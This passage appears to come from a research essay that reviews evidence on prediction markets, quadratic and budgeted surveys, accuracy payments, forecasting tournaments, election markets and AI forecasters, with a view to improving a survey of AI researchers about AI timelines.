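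*Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2026) makes a subtler argument for markets. In its main example, a contract will pay $0, $1, $2 or $3, with probabilities of 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. One trader knows only whether the payout is odd or even, and the other knows only whether it is an extreme value ($0 or $3) or a middle one ($1 or $2). Together they know the exact payout. But whatever each trader knows, the expected payout is $1.50, so both keep saying $1.50 and neither learns anything from the other.

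Suppose that the true payout is $0, and that the trader who knows the payout is an even number pays for a noisy clue, which lowers their estimate to $1.20. The other trader knows that the payout is either $0 or $3, and that the clue could not have moved the price if the payout were $3, so they immediately push the price to zero. One imperfect clue is therefore enough to make the price reflect everything both traders know. In a poll that averaged one answer from each trader, the clue would have shifted the result only slightly.

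The paper proves that this pattern is general. As information gets cheaper, a poll improves gradually, while a market can jump from being stuck to being exactly right. But the trader who paid for the clue earns less than the one who didn't. If the market uses a squared-error score, moving the price from $1.50 to $1.20 earns 0.81, minus the cost of the clue, and moving it from $1.20 to zero earns 1.44. Traders who expect this may each wait for someone else to pay for the clue.

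The assumptions are also demanding. Traders must be risk-neutral, start from the same prior and reason perfectly about one another over endless rounds, and their combined knowledge must be enough to answer the question. The last assumption could roughly hold for next year's benchmark results, if staff at several laboratories each know part of the answer. But nobody could deduce the date of HLMI by combining everything that AI researchers know today.

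The strongest result also covers only contracts that pay a different amount in every possible situation. A typical yes/no contract pays $1 in many situations and nothing in many others, and the paper shows that a market in such a contract can get stuck even when information costs very little, as long as it isn't free. The harm is limited in the paper's example, because when information is very cheap, the price gets stuck only near certainty, where another clue is hardly worth buying. Still, a contract whose payout depends on the year a milestone arrives comes closer to what the theorem requires than a contract on whether it arrives by 2030.

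## Experiments with fixed budgets and accuracy payments in questionnaires

The experiments closest in form to a stake-weighted survey come from opinion research. Several teams have given members of the public a fixed budget of credits to spend on votes for or against political proposals, at the quadratic prices described above. The votes measure how much people care about a proposal, whereas a forecasting survey measures how likely they think an event is. Respondents also gain or lose nothing on their votes, whatever happens later. These experiments can therefore show whether people can manage a budget and whether it makes their answers more informative, but not whether it makes forecasts more accurate.

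### Spending credits on political opinions

Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic voting in the wild*, asked registered American voters about ten proposals, such as raising the minimum wage. They randomly assigned 1,095 people to a Likert scale, with options from "very strongly against" to "very strongly in favor", and 1,048 to a quadratic form with 100 credits. Another 1,055 completed the Likert form and then the quadratic one. People using the quadratic form took 132 seconds on average, compared with 102 for the Likert form, and changed an answer about five times rather than once. Completion rates were similar, at 65% for the quadratic form and 68% for the Likert form.

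The budget also made people more selective. Among those who completed both forms, 13.1% gave the strongest possible Likert answer on at least eight of the ten proposals, but only 7.2% cast three or more votes on at least eight. The budget was large enough for three votes on all ten proposals, which would have used 90 credits. People seem to have preferred to save credits for the issues they cared about most.

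To test whether votes reflected how much people cared, Quarfoot and colleagues asked everyone which issues they would like to know how to take action on. Strong supporters of a proposal ticked its box about equally often in both formats, 42.3% of the time on the Likert form and 42.8% on the quadratic one. The quadratic form also showed differences among strong supporters, as those who had cast four or more votes ticked the box more often than those who had cast three. This is a weak test of how much people care, because ticking a box takes almost no effort.

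In experiments published in 2021, Ti-Chung Cheng and colleagues tested whether Likert or quadratic questionnaires better matched how people would allocate money. They randomly assigned workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to one of the two forms. One experiment asked which social causes the government should spend on, and another asked which aspects of watching a video mattered most. Each participant then said how much of a possible $35 lottery prize they would give to each option instead of keeping it. Quadratic answers matched these amounts significantly better than Likert answers did.

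Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten made the most thorough comparison in *Who cares?* (2024). In October 2018 they asked 3,551 Americans, from a panel designed to represent the country, about ten policy issues. Respondents got one of three forms at random: a Likert scale, a Likert scale followed by a question about how important the issue was to them, or a quadratic form with 100 credits. Respondents then decided how much of a possible $100 prize to give to a group campaigning for or against gun control or immigration. Four months later, 1,569 of them could write to their senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage. They could also cut a payment to a stranger who had backed one cause they probably liked and another they probably didn't.

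On both donation tasks, the quadratic form was significantly better than the plain Likert scale at separating people who acted on their opinions from people who didn't. On gun control, going from one end of the scale to the other predicted a change in donations that was 0.59 standard deviations larger with the quadratic form than with the Likert scale. On the four outcomes measured later, the quadratic form's coefficients were at least twice the Likert ones. Adding the importance question raised the Likert coefficients by at most half, and none of those gains was statistically significant. The later sample was too small to show that the quadratic form did better than the importance question.

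Some of this advantage may arise because the end of the quadratic scale is hard to reach. Cavaillé and colleagues set the top at seven votes, which used 49 of the 100 credits, so respondents who reach it are a more select group than those who tick "a great deal". A larger number of answer categories can't fully explain the advantage, because the form with the importance question had 23 categories and the quadratic one had 15 in practice.

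It is less clear that better measurement leads to better decisions. In *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?*, Bassetti, Chen and Dias gave city councillors in Brisbane a summary of residents' opinions collected with either quadratic voting or Likert scales. The councillors' votes followed residents' opinions about equally closely in both groups (slopes of 0.74 for quadratic and 0.71 for Likert). With only about 26 councillors, the pilot could easily have missed a moderate difference.

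### The size of the budget and the price of votes

The Crowd Dynamics Lab also varied the number of credits and found that votes cast with medium and large budgets matched donations better than votes cast with small ones. Cavaillé and colleagues suggest a reason: if the budget is too tight, people may cut votes more or less at random to free up credits for something else.

Too many credits can also distort answers. Quarfoot and colleagues noticed that surprisingly few people cast zero votes on an issue. They suspect that some respondents spent their last few credits on single votes for issues they had no opinion about. In a forecasting survey, these votes would look like weak beliefs. Letting respondents sell leftover credits, as in the earlier example, would reduce this problem.

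A linear price, at which every vote costs the same, would be easier to explain. In theory, it leads forecasters to spend their whole budget on the question they feel surest about, and Quarfoot and colleagues cite earlier research in which linear budgets narrowed people's answers to one or two issues. A preliminary third experiment by the Crowd Dynamics Lab found that neither a linear budget nor quadratic prices without a budget matched donations significantly better than a Likert scale did.

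The lab concludes that a quadratic survey needs both the budget and the rising price. That goes a little beyond the evidence, since a linear budget could do almost as well as a quadratic one without beating the Likert scale by a statistically significant margin. A direct comparison of linear and quadratic budgets would settle this, but Cavaillé and colleagues still listed it as future work in 2024.

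### Mental effort

In *Organize, Then Vote*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how demanding quadratic surveys are. They brought 41 people into a laboratory, dropped one whose answers were unreliable, and had the rest allocate credits among either 6 or 24 social issues. Half of each group used a plain list, and the other half first sorted the issues into positive, neutral and negative piles. Everyone watched a video about the pricing and had to pass a quiz before starting.

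Participants then rated their workload on a standard scale from 0 to 100. With the plain list, the median rating was 39 for 6 issues and 34 for 24. With the sorting step, it was 30 for 6 issues and 43 for 24. Each group had ten people, and none of these differences was statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that longer quadratic surveys are harder or that sorting makes them easier.

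The interviews are more useful. In them, 39 of the 40 participants said that working out their preferences was mentally demanding, 30 said it was difficult to choose an exact number of votes, and 10 found it taxing to track their remaining credits. Nobody in the study filled in an ordinary Likert form, so Cheng and colleagues can't say how much of this effort was due to the budget.

In the experiment by Cavaillé and colleagues, 6% of people dropped out of the quadratic form, compared with 1% for the other forms. In the study by Quarfoot and colleagues, respondents rated their experience 7.9 out of 10 with the quadratic form and 8.5 with the Likert form. Losses of this size would probably be acceptable in a survey like ESPAI, although AI researchers may have less patience than people who regularly answer surveys for rewards.

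### What carries over to forecasts

These studies suggest that ordinary people can divide 100 credits among ten questions in a couple of minutes after watching a short video. Quarfoot and colleagues' respondents also revised about 35% of their answers on the quadratic form, compared with 8% on the Likert form. If a survey showed the same AI researcher the questions on HLMI and full automation side by side, a shared budget might prompt them to notice that their two answers conflict, but nobody has tried this.

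The evidence on donations doesn't apply to forecasts. Donations are a good check on whether someone cares about gun control, but a forecast has to be checked against whether the event happens, and none of these studies included such a check. People may know which issues matter most to them and still be poor judges of which of their forecasts are most reliable.

Another risk is that respondents would use their credits to show concern. Cavaillé and colleagues found that people who cast more votes for equal pay were more likely to be women, who stood to gain from it. Similarly, an AI researcher whose job depends on coding might put extra votes on the coding question because it matters to them personally.

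The confusion could be worse with unlikely dangers. Suppose that certainty is worth 5 votes, as in the example with saleable credits. A researcher who gives some disaster a 5% chance should buy 4.5 votes on "no", while one who thinks it impossible should buy 5. They should vote almost identically even though the first may be very worried and the second not at all. A worried respondent who is used to opinion surveys might well put those votes on "yes", so the organisers would have to explain that the votes are bets.

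### When explaining the payment makes answers worse

Paying respondents for accuracy would give the votes a clear meaning, provided that people respond to the payment as theory predicts. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested whether they do in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, using the binarized scoring rule, a form of the lottery-ticket payment described earlier. Many economists now use this rule.

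About 60 undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh took part in each version of the experiment. A computer chose a red or a blue urn at random, and the students had to report the chance that it was red. At the start of each of ten rounds, the screen showed them the correct answer, such as 8 in 10. In that case, a student who reported 80% had a 96% chance of winning $8 if the urn was red and a 36% chance if it was blue, or 84% overall. Reporting 70% changed these chances to 91% and 51%, or 83% overall. Students therefore did best by reporting the true chance, but an answer ten points off lowered their chance of winning by only one percentage point, an average loss of 8 cents.

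All the students were told that honest reporting gave them the best chance of winning, but they differed in what else they learned about the payment. The table shows the percentage of reports that did not match the stated chance, first for all questions and then for those where the chance was 20%, 30%, 70% or 80%.

| What students learned about the payment | Wrong reports, all questions | Wrong reports, excluding 50% questions |
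|---|---|---|
| Only that honesty was best | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| How the draw worked, without figures | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Their chance of winning, shown after each round (last two rounds) | 34.2% | 40.6% |
| The exact chances for every possible answer | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The exact chances, plus a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% |

The students who saw the exact chances therefore gave about twice as many wrong answers as those who knew only that honesty was best. When they misreported a chance other than 50%, they tended to move towards the middle. One likely reason is hedging, since a report of 50% guarantees a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn comes up, and some students said afterwards that they chose it for that reason. Trouble combining the two chances explains part of the pattern, since the calculator reduced the errors and removed the pull towards the middle. Risk aversion doesn't seem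 to be the cause, because students' attitudes to risk did not predict their errors.

In a separate test, Danz and colleagues asked 162 people to choose among the pairs of winning chances, without asking about their beliefs. Most did not choose the best pair, which suggests that the incentives themselves are the problem.

The same thing happened on harder questions, after students had seen balls drawn from the urn and had to update their estimates. When the correct answer was well away from both 50% and certainty, 11.6% of those who saw the exact chances reported exactly 50%, compared with 2.9% of those who didn't. The problem may therefore also affect real forecasts, where nobody tells people the answer.

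The researchers also repeated a well-known study of confidence, in which people estimate their chance of having come first of four in an arithmetic contest. When participants were not given details of the payment, men's estimates were 15 percentage points higher than those of women who had performed equally well. When they were given the details, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant. These estimates concern an uncertain fact, so they are closer to forecasts than answers to the urn questions are.

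Cash payments based on the Brier score had a similar problem. In an online version with 60 people per group, explaining the payments raised the share of wrong reports from 25.6% to 39.2% on questions where the chance was not 50%. In a review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, the same three economists (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) find more broadly that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful answers.

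In a survey of AI researchers, the pull towards the middle would matter most for low and high probabilities. Someone who gives laundry-folding robots a 5% chance of arriving by 2030 could report 15% under the binarized rule. Their chance of winning would then be 2 percentage points lower if the robots don't arrive and 18 points higher if they do. Their overall chance would fall from 95.25% to 94.25%, which many people would accept as insurance against the robots arriving. The experiment did not test stated chances below 20%, but it found a stronger pull at 20% and 80% than at 30% and 70%.

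These results don't show that ESPAI's flat $50 is better than payment for accuracy, because every group in the main experiment earned money under the same rule and none received a flat fee. Danz and colleagues also cite earlier research in which payment rules that reward truthful reports worked better than other rules, and paying for accuracy worked better than not paying. But their own results weaken the case for choosing a formula on theoretical grounds. The students who reported most accurately didn't know the formula, so its details can't have made them honest.

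The simplest response would be to tell respondents that they will earn the most by answering honestly, and leave out the numbers. Leaving them out may be harder with AI researchers than with the undergraduates, only one of whom asked for the details. Many AI researchers train models with squared-error or logarithmic loss and would recognise the formula. They might also use it better. Among the students with a calculator, those who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking made fewer errors. A pilot with AI researchers could test both possibilities cheaply by randomly varying the explanation.

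### Simpler payments

Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less precise beliefs, so that organisers can use simpler payments in which a wrong answer costs more. For example, organisers could ask which outcome is most likely and pay a prize if that answer is right. The original study of confidence did this by paying $1 to people who correctly guessed their rank. It found a gap between men and women similar to the one that Danz and colleagues found when they withheld the details of the payment. This is encouraging, but the comparison between the studies is only indirect.

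A survey on AI timelines could offer a prize for naming the five-year period in which a milestone arrives. This would be easy for respondents to understand and leave them no way to hedge. But it would reveal only the most likely period, which can be much earlier than the median. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 25% chance of arriving in 2027–2031, 20% in 2032–2036 and 15% in 2037–2041, with the rest spread thinly over later decades. To maximize their chance of winning, they should name 2027–2031, even though their median falls in 2037–2041 and they see a 75% chance that the milestone will arrive after the period they named. If newspapers reported these answers as expected dates, AI would seem closer than respondents think it is.

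Organisers could instead ask only whether a belief is above some cutoff, as in Healy's menu of bets. For example, respondents could choose between a prize if the milestone arrives by 2030 and a ticket with a 30% chance of the same prize. Someone who thinks the milestone is 60% likely would reduce their chance of winning by 30 percentage points if they took the ticket. Under the binarized rule, reporting 30% instead of 60% would reduce it by only 9 points. The incentive is still weak for people close to the cutoff, but mistakes there matter less. Three such questions with different cutoffs would place each belief in one of four ranges, which is probably precise enough for most of ESPAI's tasks, but not to distinguish a 1% chance from one in a million.

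### Language models with a fictional currency

One small experiment combined forecasts by language models with stakes of varying size. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, had six models answer 100 mathematics and logic questions. Three other models, Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking, predicted which of these answers would be correct. In the control condition, they only said yes or no. In the betting condition, they also staked between 1 and 100,000 units of an invented currency on each prediction, at even odds, from a starting balance of a million. The models saw their results after each of four rounds.

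Each condition had nine runs and 5,400 predictions. Accuracy was 81.5% with betting and 79.1% without, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .089). Between the first and last rounds, accuracy rose by 12 percentage points with betting and 2.9 points without. The betting runs started about 4 points behind, so some of their larger gain was catching up.

Neither condition was very accurate compared with a simple baseline. Four of the six answering models were right at least 90% of the time, and the other two were usually wrong. Always predicting "correct" for the first four and "incorrect" for the other two would have scored about 86%. Much of the improvement between rounds may have come from learning which models were usually right.

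The size of the stakes was more informative. Predictions with stakes of up to 1,000 units were right 73.9% of the time, compared with 76.0% for stakes up to 10,000 and 89.1% for stakes up to 40,000. Of the 170 largest bets, 168 (98.8%) were right. This is a little surprising, because a risk-neutral bettor should stake the maximum on its surest predictions until the money runs out, which would have meant at least 360 bets of 100,000 units over the nine runs. The models spread their money more cautiously, so their stakes roughly indicated their confidence.

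The pattern probably overstates how well stakes tracked confidence, because Todasco grouped the bets by absolute size. The average balance had grown from 1 million to 4.3 million by the start of the last round, when accuracy was also highest. A stake of 40,000 was 4% of the initial balance but less than 1% of the later one, so bets may have been large partly because they were made late. Small bets are also hard to interpret, since Qwen staked a single unit on every prediction in one opening round. The most useful addition would be a third condition in which the models state a probability for each answer. Without it, the experiment can't show whether stakes reveal more about a forecaster's confidence than a direct question would.

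## Trials of markets against polls on the same questions

The largest trials comparing markets and polls on the same questions took place in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project at the University of Pennsylvania, assigned some volunteers to prediction markets and others to prediction polls. In a prediction poll, people state probabilities and earn scores for accuracy, and the organisers combine the forecasts with a formula.

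### The 2017 comparison

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017) reports the main trial. Over two seasons, more than 2,400 people forecast 261 events, such as whether a world leader would stay in power. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a market or a poll. Traders bought and sold contracts among themselves with play money, and a leaderboard ranked them by earnings. Poll members worked alone or in teams, and their leaderboard ranked them by Brier score.

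Nobody in either group won or lost money on a forecast. Anyone who made at least 25 forecasts in a season received a $250 gift certificate regardless of accuracy, a flat payment like ESPAI's $50. Participants competed for points, a place on the leaderboard and promotion to superforecaster status.

In both seasons, the market price was more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. But when the researchers used their formula to combine the team forecasts, the polls were more accurate than the market. Atanasov later wrote in *Scientific American* that the polls cut errors by 10–20%. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, the analysis left out the superforecasters, so a few exceptional forecasters can't explain the result. The polls' lead was largest early in long-running questions.

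The ranking therefore depended on how the researchers processed the answers. ESPAI averages its respondents' curves with equal weight, so a market that beat such an average might have done so by aggregating forecasts better. The trial can't isolate the effect of asking for probabilities either, since the winning polls also had team discussion and regular scores.

### Asking the traders what they believed

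*Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) compared the two methods more cleanly by using the same people for both. In the tournament's third season, 535 traders had to state the probability of an event before they could place an order on it. They earned nothing for stating it accurately, so their answers resembled those in an opinion survey, except that a play-money bet followed each one. The analysis covered 113 yes/no questions, which stayed open for 102 days on average.

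The table gives the Brier score for each way of combining the stated beliefs. The tournament added the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the scores on yes/no questions compared with the version used so far. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.5.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of all stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Average of the most recent 20% | 0.249 |
| The same, weighted by past accuracy | 0.217 |
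| The same, then pushed away from 50% | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Midpoint of the market price and the 0.210 forecast | 0.210 |

The first step discards old forecasts. If a candidate drops out of an election in September, forecasts from July are out of date, but a simple average counts them as much as yesterday's. A market price comes from the latest trade, so it doesn't have this problem. Keeping only the newest fifth of the forecasts closed about 60% of the gap between the simple average and the market, so the simple average's use of old forecasts explained much of the market's apparent advantage.

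The second step gives more weight to people with a good record. Dana and colleagues scored everyone on the questions that had already resolved and assigned each person a weight, from 0.1 for the worst forecaster to 1 for the best. They then raised the weights to the fourth power, which makes the differences much larger. A weight of 0.5 becomes 0.0625, so the best forecaster counts 16 times as much as a person with that weight.

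The third step, called extremizing, moves the average away from 50%. If p is the weighted average, the final forecast is

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

This turns 60% into 69% and 70% into 84%, and leaves 50% unchanged. One reason to do this is that random errors tend to pull people's estimates towards the middle of the scale. Another is that each person knows only part of the evidence. If ten people have each found a different clue that makes an event 70% likely, someone who knew all ten clues would be much more than 70% confident.

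Suppose that three recent forecasters, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 before these are raised to the fourth power, say 80%, 60% and 30%. Their simple average is 57%. Weighting by track record raises it to 79%, because the best forecaster gets almost all the weight, and extremizing raises it to 93%. The formula is aggressive, but the researchers had set its parameters using data from an earlier season, not the questions they tested it on.

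The combined beliefs' final score of 0.210 was better than the market's 0.227, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .15). The paper reports a 12% reduction, although the scores imply about 7%. The midpoint of the price and the combined beliefs had the same average score as the beliefs alone, but it beat the price more consistently, on 85% of the questions, and that difference was significant. The traders' answers therefore contained information that the price did not reflect.

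The stated beliefs helped most when the outcome was a long way off. In the first half of the time a question was open, they scored 0.232 and the price scored 0.271, where lower is better. In the second half, the price did slightly better, with 0.185 against 0.191. Dana and colleagues suspected that some early traders couldn't find anyone to trade with, so the price didn't reflect what they knew. But adding the beliefs attached to these unmatched orders didn't improve the forecast, and the reason for the early advantage is still unclear.

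This pattern was found over a few months, so it is weak evidence that beliefs would do even better than prices on AI milestones that are decades away. The traders also saw the current price before they stated a belief, so their answers could draw on information already reflected in the market. AI researchers surveyed without a market would not have that information.

The formula would also be hard to apply to ESPAI. Everyone answers at about the same time, so there are no old forecasts to discard. Weighting by record requires questions that resolve, and Atanasov estimates that a track record takes about twenty of them. The organisers could add twenty questions about the coming year, but this would help only if the people who are good at those are also good at longer-range forecasts. Extremizing is riskier, because the formula would turn an average of 5% for human extinction into 0.3%, and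 nobody knows whether the degree of extremizing that suits questions about elections and border disputes also suits questions about extinction.

### Automated market makers and elite forecasters

The market in the 2017 trial was a double auction, in which a trade happens only when one person's offer to buy matches another's offer to sell. *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) found that this put the market at a disadvantage. In the third season, the project also ran a market with Hanson's automated market maker, which always offers to trade, and randomly assigned 664 people to the auction and 679 to the market maker. Across 147 questions, the auction scored 0.245, significantly worse than the market maker's 0.211. The auction did worst on questions with few traders and in the early part of the period each question was open.

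In the fourth season, they compared the market maker with team polls on 136 questions. They also separated elite forecasters, who had finished in the top 2% of their group in an earlier season, from everyone else. The table gives the Brier scores on the same scale as before, with the number of people in brackets.

| | Other forecasters | Elite forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market with market maker | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) |
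| Team poll with formula | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |

The polls did slightly better than the markets in both columns, but the difference was not significant. The choice of forecasters had about three times as much effect as the choice of method. A simple average of the elite poll forecasts scored 0.166, better than the full formula applied to three times as many ordinary forecasters. With two of the ten elite teams, or 24 to 28 people, the simple average still scored about 0.176.

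The elite comparison is less reliable than the other comparison because the elite forecasters weren't randomly assigned, and most of the experienced ones chose to stay with the polls. The elite polls also benefited from extremizing. When Atanasov and colleagues extremized the elite market's prices to the same degree, the market improved from 0.173 to 0.161, leaving almost no difference between the two methods.

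These results suggest that a survey of AI researchers has far more respondents than a good forecast needs, but they don't justify surveying only the most eminent researchers. The elite forecasters were selected for their past accuracy, whereas ESPAI selects people by where they have published. Atanasov and colleagues cite earlier research in which education, professional experience and eminence had little to do with accuracy.

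Prediction polls also seem to rank ordinary forecasters better than markets do. The correlation between people's rankings in one season and the next was 0.38 in the polls and 0.20 in the markets. The correlation was probably lower in the markets because one large bet can decide a trader's ranking for the whole season. But people who became elite forecasters through a market were about as accurate in the following season's polls as those who became elite through polls.

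### Play money and real money

All the tournament's markets used play money, so markets and polls may not be equally accurate when traders can lose real money. Dana and colleagues cite studies from 2001 and 2004 in which play-money markets were as accurate as real-money ones. They also cite evidence that busy real-money markets can attract naive traders whose bets distort prices.

Play money may work partly because everyone starts with the same amount. The people who have the most later, and so the most influence on prices, are those who have been right before. In a real-money market, someone who made a fortune elsewhere can move the price on their first day. But real money can attract people who would not spend a week researching a question for a place on a leaderboard.

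Evidence from sports suggests that the gains in accuracy from real-money betting can be small. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared betting markets with polls and simple statistical models. According to Dana and colleagues' summary, the markets were only slightly more accurate than polls across thousands of American football games, and models with two or three parameters were nearly as accurate as the markets. But football fans see betting odds all the time, so their poll answers may partly reflect the market.

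None of this shows how AI researchers would respond to play money. Many earn enough that a $50 prize would mean little, and a public ranking among colleagues might motivate them more. A ranking might also put off those who don't want a public record of their mistakes.

### Elections

Advocates of prediction markets often cite elections, where the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange, have the longest modern record. According to the literature review in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026), the market was closer to the result 74% of the time when compared with 964 polls from the US presidential elections of 1988 to 2004.

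Comparisons with election polls are weak evidence of whether a market would beat ESPAI, because most election polls ask people how they intend to vote. A June poll that puts a candidate at 52% measures opinion in June, which the pollster may well expect to change by November. Cutting, Hughes-Berheim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are Betting Markets Better than Polling in Predicting Political Elections?* that polls don't always ask people who they think will win, whereas bettors bet on who will win. ESPAI asks respondents for forecasts, so the proper comparison would be with a poll that asks voters how likely each candidate is to win.

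Statistical models that turn polls into probabilities are harder for markets to beat than polls alone. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) compared three of these models with prediction markets in the 2024 US election, using trading data supplied by Kalshi, an American exchange. The table shows average daily Brier scores for the last month of the campaign, or for the part of that month when Kalshi's contracts were trading. The scores use the ordinary scale, on which a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

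| | Presidency | 7 battleground states | 19 Senate races | 24 House districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket (exchange) | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 | 0.229 (16 districts) |
| Kalshi (exchange) | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| PredictIt (exchange with a betting limit) | 0.219 | – | – | – |
| Silver Bulletin (model) | 0.241 | – | – | – |
| FiveThirtyEight (model) | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.192 |
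| The Economist (model) | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 | – |

The lead in the presidential race is weak evidence because it comes from a single event. The exchanges without betting limits gave Donald Trump an average chance of 57–60%, the models gave 50–51%, and he won. If one forecaster gives an event a 60% chance and another gives it 50%, and the event happens, the odds that the first is the better forecaster rise by a factor of only 1.2. Scoring the forecasts on thirty separate days doesn't change this, because they were all about the same election. The seven battleground states add less evidence than seven independent races would, because Trump won them all and their results tend to move together.

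The Senate races are a better test, since there were nineteen of them and they didn't all go the same way. Kalshi beat FiveThirtyEight there by only 0.004. FiveThirtyEight's model did much better in the House districts, where Kalshi's prices were more accurate in only four of the 24. Kalshi opened those contracts six days before the election, and they drew $236,000 in total, less than $10,000 each, compared with about $10 million for the Senate races. Crane and Strumpf acknowledge that the sample is too small to tell whether thin markets or chance explains the result. But it is consistent with the tournament, in which the double auction did worst on questions with few traders. A market on when robots will fold laundry would probably attract even less money than a House race.

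Crane and Strumpf also calculate the returns from trusting a model and betting against Kalshi's prices. Bets based on FiveThirtyEight's forecasts would have lost 92 cents per dollar on the presidency and gained 58 cents per dollar on the House districts. *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds*, another study of the 2024 elections, favours this kind of test because daily Brier scores can reward a faulty model whose forecast happens to drift towards the winner. In late August, for example, Silver Bulletin's forecast for Trump rose for two weeks and then fell back, because the model adjusted for an expected temporary rise in Kamala Harris's polls that never came. A daily score would give the model credit for those two weeks. The profit test corrects for that kind of error, but its presidential result still comes from a single election.

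The study mainly examines who was trading. About 86% of the traders in Kalshi's election markets were men and half were under 30, and critics had argued that such an unrepresentative group would produce biased prices. But among people who made more than 100 trades, who accounted for 93% of the volume, the direction of bets was unrelated to the politics of the area where they lived. People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Harris.

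Crane and Strumpf conclude that the chance of profit leads serious traders to set aside their preferences. PredictIt, which limits each trader to $850 per contract, fits this explanation. Its prices were less accurate than those of the other exchanges, and in 2016 its traders' bets had followed their party registration fairly closely. PredictIt also differs from the other exchanges in its fees and users, so the limit may not be the only cause. Preferences could also distort prices in a small market among AI researchers, many of whom have strong hopes or fears about the technology and would be trading for small sums.

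### AI forecasters

By November 2026, AI systems had equalled or beaten the best human forecasters on standard questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) cites their results on ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, and in the Metaculus Cup, an online forecasting contest. The best systems usually come from specialised start-ups, and Alexander puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind them.

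Most of these systems consist of a general model and a program that guides it through a long research process. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander asked one of them, from the company FutureSearch, how likely the rate of colds in the United States was to halve by 2040. It used three subordinate agents, cited 212 sources and estimated 7%. This took five minutes and cost $8. A rival system's estimate was 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5–10%. The agreement is reassuring, but all three could be wrong, and nobody can score them until 2040.

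At $8 each, forecasts for ESPAI's 39 tasks would cost about $312, while the survey pays its respondents roughly $100,000. AI systems are therefore a serious alternative to both surveys and markets for anyone who only wants a forecast. They can't replace a survey as a measure of what AI researchers believe, and they could make that harder to find out. A researcher who earns more for accuracy has a good reason to spend $8 and copy an AI system's answer. This would probably improve the forecast, but the organisers would no longer learn the researcher's own view.

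AI systems can also trade. One founder told Alexander that their system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Founders whose systems lost money presumably had less reason to mention it, so the story is a poor guide to typical returns. Still, a profit of that size means some of Kalshi's prices were badly wrong and the system could identify them.

AI systems that do well on standard questions may not do as well on other kinds. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems had improved since then but were still behind the best humans. The institute is preparing a new test. AI progress is another exception, since both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

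Questions about cause and effect are harder to test. If recessions often follow one party's victories, the party may be causing them, or voters may be turning to it when the economy is already weakening. The institute's researchers are using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens. It is uncertain whether skill at predicting the game carries over to real policies.

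Human and machine forecasts of long-term and rare events also remain largely untested. The median question in the Good Judgment tournament stayed open for 82 days, and the preprint of *Crowd prediction systems* lists long-term trends and rare events among the subjects for future work. Much of ESPAI concerns long-term or rare events, and its question about human extinction concerns an event that is both.

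## Scientists who were surveyed and then traded on research results

The closest existing test of the proposal comes from psychology and economics, where researchers answered a survey about findings in their own fields and then received money to trade on the same findings. They predicted whether each published result would replicate, meaning it would appear again when another team repeated the study with new participants. In the four main projects, about half of the results replicated.

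### From survey to payout

In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (2015), Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues ran markets on 44 psychology studies that a replication project was repeating, all from three leading journals. The first round, in November 2012, covered 23 studies, and the second, in October 2014, covered 21. They recruited traders by emailing the mailing list of the Open Science Framework, a site where researchers share their plans and data. In the second round, they also invited members of the replication project. The traders, 47 in the first round and 45 in the second, ranged from graduate students to professors.

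Before trading, participants estimated the chance that each study would replicate and rated their own knowledge of the topic on a five-point scale. Each then received an account with $100. A contract paid $1 if the replication found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original, and nothing otherwise. An effect counted as significant if its p-value was below 0.05, meaning that a result at least that strong would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect.

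An automated market maker of Hanson's type took the other side of every trade. A trader could move one price from 50% to about 55% with $10, or to 82% with the full $100. A trader who spread the $100 evenly over all 23 studies could move each price by only about two points. The $100 therefore worked much like the budget in a stake-weighted survey.

Trading lasted two weeks. On average, 27 people made 57 trades on each study, and no small group dominated the trading. The team paid the traders about five months after the first round closed and four and a half months after the second. If a replication was still unfinished by then, the team settled its contract at market value. It barred 14 participants from trading on replications they were helping to carry out. Eight replicators in the first round and one in the second already knew their results when the markets closed, but they had agreed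 to keep them secret.

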